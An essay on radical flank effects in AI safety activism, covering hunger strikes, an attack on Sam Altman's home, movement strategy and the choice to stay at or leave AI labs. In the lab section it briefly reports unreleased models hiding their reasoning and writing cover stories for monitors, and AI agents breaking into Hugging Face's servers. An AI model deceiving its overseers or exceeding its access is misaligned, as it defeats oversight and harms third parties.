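The main evidence on how radicals affect moderates' funding is still Herbert Haines's work on the US civil rights movement, which introduced the term "radical flank effect" in 1984. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) reviews Haines's later book, which tracked outside income at seven organizations from 1952 to 1970. Moderate groups' income generally rose from 1957. Income at the two most radical groups, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee and the Congress of Racial Equality, fell after 1965. Haines concluded that white donors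 had responded to radicalism by funding moderates rather than abandoning the cause. But 46 percent of the income figures were estimates or missing, and the seven organizations do not include the Black Panthers, whom Haines credits with making moderates more acceptable. Donors may also have been responding to the moderates' own achievements.

Haines makes a similar argument about legislation. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 met long-standing demands of moderate groups when many Black Americans were losing patience with gradual methods. This is the closest historical parallel to Elmore's bargaining threat, but here too it is hard to rule out other causes.

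In 2015, Chenoweth and Schock reported no evidence that armed groups helped the mass nonviolent campaigns they fought alongside. They also warned that research on flank effects suffers from "biases of case selection", since researchers tend to study famous movements that won.

### The AI hunger strikes, the threat and the attack

In 2025, a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, the UK and India went on hunger strike against superintelligent AI. Michael Trazzi, who fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices, told Transformer that the way to pressure a company was "by actually being annoying", not with a one-day protest. The strikes got press coverage, which Trazzi took as a sign of public support. But coverage only measures attention, and Transformer gives no figures on whether any moderate group gained supporters, money or access.

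A larger test of a company's willingness to respond began in November 2026, when Elliot Callender, aged 22, started a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that he reached the tenth day on 2 December. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) lists among his demands that Anthropic stop work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself, stop training AI at all, andlobby for a treaty with at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue. Callender set eight conditions and promised to end the strike if any one was met, according to *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (TechSpot, 2026).

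This makes it easy to check whether the strike achieved its stated aim, but harder to say why if it did, because Anthropic was already under pressure from other protesters. *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) reported a demonstration at the same offices on 19 November, four days before Callender's first daily update. For there to be a flank effect, the strike would also have to change outcomes for moderates, for instance by leading Anthropic to offer outside evaluators something it had previously refused. The experiments are little help in predicting this, because a hunger striker harms nobody else, whereas the participants in 2022 read about people who threw stones.

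In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat purportedly made by an activist whom reports described as a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. On 10 April 2026, someone firebombed the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, outside the company's headquarters. Moreno-Gama had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat forum of PauseAI, which condemned the attack.

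Simpson and colleagues define a radical flank as a distinct activist group, so one person posting in an open forum doesn't qualify. But journalists still named PauseAI in the story because of the forum messages. The researcher Anton Leicht had argued in September 2025 that popular campaigning would expose reasonable organizations to association with "perceived crackpot protesters". The coverage shows that journalists make that association, but it doesn't show how many readers thought worse of PauseAI, let alone of policy groups such as ControlAI.

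The evidence on public reaction to the April attack is mostly anecdotal. Transformer found AI safety people condemning it and Instagram and Reddit users cheering it. A reporter selected those comments, so they may not be representative, and people who applaud an attack on a billionaire don't necessarily support AI regulation. The article also cites an NBC News poll in which voters felt very negative about AI, but a single poll can't show whether the attack changed anyone's mind.

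### A break-even sum

Someone deciding whether to fund a lawful but disruptive campaign could weigh its likely benefit against the chance that it leads to violence. Suppose moderates gain G points of public support if the campaign stays peaceful and lose L points if it turns violent. If p is the chance of violence, the expected change in support is (1 − p)G − pL, which is positive only when p is below G/(G + L).

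The Just Stop Oil survey gives a G of 2.6 points. This is generous to the protesters because it includes the whole rise, even whatever the climate summit contributed. It also comes from a campaign that unlawfully blocked a motorway. No study here provides an estimate of L, so the values of L below are assumptions.

- If L is 10 points, the campaign pays while the chance of violence is below 2.6/12.6, or about 21 percent.
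- If L is 30 points, the limit is 2.6/32.6, or about 8 percent.

If Just Stop Oil caused only a third of the rise, G is about 0.9 and the limits fall to roughly 8 and 3 percent. A small gain in support therefore justifies very little risk of violence, unless the violence would do moderates little harm.

That last possibility is conceivable, because in the 2022 experiments moderates gained support even when the radicals threw stones and bottles. But throwing a firebomb at someone's home is much worse, and the public is much less familiar with AI safety's moderates than the participants were with the peaceful group, which they had just read about.

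The calculation should count only the chance of violence that would not have happened without the campaign. Nobody has shown that a lawful protest caused either of the two incidents, although two within six months look alarming for a small movement. The calculation also leaves out salience, access, repression and how long the gains and losses last. It counts an attack only as a loss of popularity for moderates, but the risk of people being hurt is a reason to prevent violence whatever the result.

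### Signs of a positive or negative effect

| Outcome | Sign that the radicals are helping | Sign that they are hurting |
|---|---|---|
| Support for moderates | People who know both groups rate the moderate one higher than before | People confuse the two, or call the moderates extreme |
| Support for the policy | It holds or rises among people who were not already sympathetic | It falls among skeptics, or splits along party lines |
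| Salience | Coverage states the demand and quotes moderates on it | Coverage is mostly about disruption and arrests |
| Funding | New donors come to moderate groups and mention the protests | Donors leave, or require groups to cut ties |
| Access | Officials or companies offer moderates something they had refused | Meetings stop, or company staff avoid outside groups |
| Repression | Authorities leave lawful protest alone | Politicians cite the radicals to restrict everyone's protests |

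Any of these could happen for other reasons, so a group needs a baseline from before the protest or attack. Social Change Lab could measure opinion before the M25 protests because it had learned the dates in advance. AI safety groups could do the same for a planned protest, but they would have no warning of an attack, so they would need to run the same short poll every few months. It would ask whether people have heard of PauseAI, Stop AI and ControlAI and whether they can tell them apart. If most people can't, moderates have little reason to expect to benefit from the contrast with radicals. They may have to draw the distinction themselves. In *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, moderate climate activists gained support by openly distancing themselves from radicals.

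## Choosing how activists, policy groups and lab staff deal with one another

Movement ecology's advice that groups with different methods should cooperate makes sense only when their goals are compatible. A lobbyist and a protester who both want a treaty can divide the work. But a protester who wants AI companies to stop and a researcher who wants a careful company to stay in the lead may each see the other's success as a setback.

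Anthropic's chief executive takes the second view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He prefers what he calls a race to the top, in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, attracts staff with it, and sees rivals copy it. This works best for the company in front, and Amodei admits that being in front also speeds up the whole field, which is the main harm to someone who wants frontier AI stopped.

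Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to Amodei the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the US tries to negotiate a slowdown with China, and he disagrees with Amodei about whether Anthropic should keep training more capable models. But he supports Amodei's proposals for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside each company with roughly an employee's access.

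So it is better to ask who is an ally on a particular decision than who belongs to the movement. A simple test is whether each side would be glad if the other got what it is currently asking for. Some lab staff would pass this test with PauseAI. Da Rui and Fournes distinguish company leaders who race because they think rivals will race anyway from those who are reckless about the danger. They also agree that one country or company pausing alone is not a long-term solution. A researcher who would welcome a treaty binding every company can therefore work with PauseAI, even while working for one of those companies.

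### Whether to build a mass movement

The case against a mass movement includes the difficulty of changing its demands, as well as its association with fringe protesters. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* argues that a popular movement holds together around a few simple demands, and that changing them can feel like betrayal. But AI policy has to change as the technology does. A movement founded on a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, or on a rule for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, would now be campaigning for something unworkable.

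Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count road deaths. Nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction, so members of an AI safety movement would have no agreed way to tell whether a new demand was better than the old one. They might even celebrate a step that can be counterproductive. Leicht's example is companies keeping their most advanced models for internal use. Madison Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies were debating that step. Anthropic's spokesperson told her that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

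Leicht also expects simpler causes, such as general hostility to corporations or technology, to take over a movement whose demands are hard to follow. Companies could co-opt the movement's demands as well as its members. For example, a treaty that banned frontier training but exempted an approved industry safety consortium might satisfy much of the public while letting the biggest developers continue their work.

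Organizing could also damage the support AI safety already has. In 2025, 99 US senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws after populists such as Steve Bannon had campaigned against it. Leicht thinks the campaign worked because senators believed the opposition was spontaneous. If AI safety donors had paid to organize it, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as astroturf, a funded campaign posing as a grassroots one.

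Da Rui and Fournes reply that a pause is a means of preventing catastrophe and that they would back a better means if one emerged. But they say a movement needs one clear demand and can't rally behind a hedged set of policies, which is close to conceding Leicht's point. Their demand should at least go out of date more slowly than a computing threshold, because a call for a treaty leaves the technical limits to policy groups, who can revise them.

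They list five ways their movement could fail. The last column of this table is an assessment of their safeguards.

| Failure | Early sign | PauseAI's safeguard | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People think the West would pause alone and China would win | Others quote PauseAI's materials to justify racing | It asks only for a binding treaty and plans Asian chapters | It has no organized presence in Asia yet |
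| People see it as anti-technology | The press calls it Luddite, or supporters describe themselves that way | Message discipline and distance from general anti-AI groups | The distance may cost it allies with large memberships |
| Other causes capture it | Chapters' messages drift from its core values | A charter, a code of conduct and a revocable brand license | These control the name, not what members want |
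| People associate it with violence | A faction near it advocates or uses violence | Strict nonviolence and public disavowal | It can't vet everyone who posts in an open forum |
| It takes money from better work | It raises funds from the same donors as that work | Varied funding and regular checks on cost-effectiveness | As it admits, the effect is hard to observe |

The table omits two of Leicht's best arguments, which concern outdated demands and the astroturf charge. PauseAI could address the first by having policy groups review its demand on an agreed date each year. Publishing its donors would help with the second, since opponents do the most damage by revealing undisclosed funding.

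Part of this dispute is out of date, because Leicht was writing a year before the surge of sign-ups in September 2026 and before unions and climate groups formed Irreplaceable. A popular movement about AI now exists, and AI safety donors can only decide which parts of it to support. Leicht's alternative is narrow groups with their own constituencies, such as Encode, which combined youth advocacy with legislation against child sexual abuse material. A nurses' union campaigning about AI in hospitals would fit that description, and its members would be hard to dismiss as astroturf. Funding such groups openly for a specific shared demand avoids more of Leicht's objections than funding a general AI safety movement.

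Leicht points out that much AI policy meets the public's wish for regulation without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Donors should therefore worry if legislators respond to the movement by passing laws on other AI issues and the movement's members are satisfied.

### How much to ask for

California's SB 1047 is the best-known moderate proposal to fail. The 2024 bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut a model down. It would not have required them to slow down. After amendments, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill spared smaller developers by covering only the largest and most expensive models, and one of Newsom's objections was that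 this limit could give the public a false sense of security.

A year later, Newsom signed a weaker bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't require audits or a shutdown capability. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. By November 2026, Amodei was proposing a federal law with compulsory testing and a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei wanted the law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further.

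The modest laws may have made stronger ones easier to pass, or the faster pace of AI may have changed minds on its own. But the veto shows that moderate terms don't stop powerful companies from fighting a bill. A policy group should give up a provision in exchange for a specific vote or endorsement, not in the hope of looking reasonable.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives another reason for moderation in *The epistemic advantages of working as a moderate* (2025). He uses "moderates" to mean people who look for fairly cheap safety measures that AI companies might adopt. Their audience at the companies is well informed and will notice if they get a detail wrong. Campaigners for drastic restrictions often address a public that can't check their technical claims, so they can repeat the same mistake for years. Shlegeris accepts that working with companies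 can make moderates too friendly to them. His argument doesn't settle whether drastic restrictions are right.

Critics of moderates suspect them of hiding what they think. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares, president of MIRI, urges people in AI policy to state their fears plainly. He finds that officials react better when the speaker isn't embarrassed by the subject. A related criticism is that insiders may need to hold certain beliefs to justify their work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, remarks that Amodei "has to take this position" that competence and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. This is a reason to discount Amodei's reassurance, even if he is sincere.

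Shlegeris and Soares are closer than they seem, because a group can make a moderate demand without pretending that it would be enough. Lifland does this by supporting outside testing while saying that AI research should pause. Lab staff did something similar in *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed. It asked the US government only to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. This was mild enough for OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder to sign, and signers could add comments that went further. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing such tools before the government got involved.

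A moderate group has gone wrong when a legislator who has dealt with it for a year would be shocked to learn how dangerous its staff think AI is. A group with drastic demands should be able to name a mistake it stopped making after an informed critic pointed it out.

### Working at a lab, speaking out or leaving

The first argument for working at a lab is that insiders have information outsiders lack. More than two dozen sources told Mills about the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, where many employees no longer believed that the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some of those models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote cover stories for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. The sources were anonymous and Mills doesn't give a number for "many", but outsiders would have had little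 chance of learning this without them.

Influence is harder to demonstrate. Staff told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI answered that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, while Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Amodei's "race to the top" also gives new recruits some influence, because he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing toward superintelligence and so encourages rivals to do the same. A safety researcher who joins Anthropic may be contributing to both the race to the top and the race toward superintelligence.

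The risks of speaking out while employed depend on what a person says and to whom. OpenAI's chief scientist could sign the July statement without much risk, but that autumn the company fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI says an investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers say the company put its own interests before safety.

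Korbak was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak says talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and according to the researchers' letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

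OpenAI has not said which information it believes the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, the case is a warning to lab staff. If OpenAI is right, good intentions don't excuse breaking confidentiality rules, and people who break them can lose the access that made the job worthwhile. If the researchers are right, a company can punish staff for contact with an evaluator it invited in. Anyone whose work involves outsiders should get written permission that says what they may share. Activists who press a lab employee for secrets are asking that person to risk a career's influence for one disclosure.

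Resigning brings more freedom and, sometimes, a huge audience. Jacob Coxon's posts on leaving Anthropic in September 2026 reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to PBS. Fortune (2026) quotes Coxon's charge that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first". Fortune also notes that dramatic resignations are fairly common in the industry, so the next person to leave can't count on the same attention. People who leave also know less each month about what the company is doing.

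On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted this. Neither Lotz nor ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) credits activists, policy groups or staff with the delay. ABC News does say that pressure on the industry had mounted in recent months, but only as background. Callender's hunger strike outside Anthropic is an unlikely cause, because the company's spokesperson had already mentioned pretraining delays in Mills's article of 24 November, when the strike was about a day old.

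The best evidence of what changed Amodei's mind about speed is his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he cites AI's growing ability to build its successors and the Hugging Face incident. He links the phrase "pacing the frontier" to the employees' statement, so he evidently knew of it, but he doesn't say that it persuaded him. The essay also commits Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators, so Elmore's hope has come true at one company, though apparently not because of public anger.

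The delay also raises the question of safetywashing, which means using safety work or language to make continued AI development look responsible. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and been due to spend the time on later stages anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a sham. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues.

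Anthropic has also made a less noticed promise, which may matter more, to experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help develop better ones. Lifland's group estimates that if the company kept this up while AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. The 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants in law would delay it by about two months. Anthropic staff who want to know whether they have any influence could press the company to adopt the longer wait now, since it has already endorsed the principle.

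People who join a lab for its safety work should write down beforehand what would make them speak out or leave, and give a copy to a friend outside the industry. A salary and company shares make it easy to relax those conditions later. Two warning signs are a year in which none of their objections changed the company's plans, and a manager who discourages contact with evaluators.

### What to do about a more radical group

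PauseAI's code of conduct for protesters bans physical and verbal aggression, and da Rui and Fournes promise that the group will publicly dissociate itself from anyone who advocates violence and refuse to ally with them. They think the damage from such an association would be reversible if PauseAI acts fast and catastrophic if it doesn't. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that after the attack on Sam Altman's home, both PauseAI and Stop AI said the suspect had never been a member. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* also calls such attacks "morally wrong", which is a better reason to condemn them than the harm to the group's image.

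The second, vaguer part of the rule is that PauseAI also refuses to ally with groups whose tactics would undermine its longer-term objectives. That could cover a group planning sabotage, or one that is merely rude to politicians PauseAI hopes to meet. Refusing to cooperate with the rude group may be sensible, but publicly denouncing it would treat a disagreement about manners as a danger to people.

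The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, hired the journalist John Sherman to lead its public engagement. The center's *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement* said he would make AI risk "a kitchen-table conversation". According to a forum post by dirk, the center soon fired Sherman for saying that members of the public would try to destroy AI labs if they understood how great the risk was. dirk, relaying a tweet by Liron Shapira, objected that giving in to a pressure campaign made the critics look right. The post is a secondhand account by a critic of the firing and doesn't include the center's own explanation.

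If the account is accurate, Sherman made a prediction and did not call for an attack, so PauseAI's rule against people who advocate violence would not have applied. But many listeners won't notice the difference, and an organization can reasonably expect its director of public engagement to foresee that. PauseAI could have published a correction in which Sherman said that nobody should attack a lab, and dismissed him only if he refused or made a similar remark again. A dismissal without a public explanation leaves other staff guessing which remarks are forbidden, and they are likely to say less about the risk.

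Moderate groups can ignore most lawful groups whose style they dislike. They should endorse one only if they would defend its methods to a legislator. If a group advocates or uses violence, moderates should disown it immediately and by name. When others use unlawful but nonviolent tactics such as blockades, a moderate group usually needs only a short statement that it was not involved and works differently. The Austrian experiment suggests that openly keeping a distance can win moderates support. But a moderate group that issues such statements every week has probably started to care more about its reputation with officials than about what it wants them to do.
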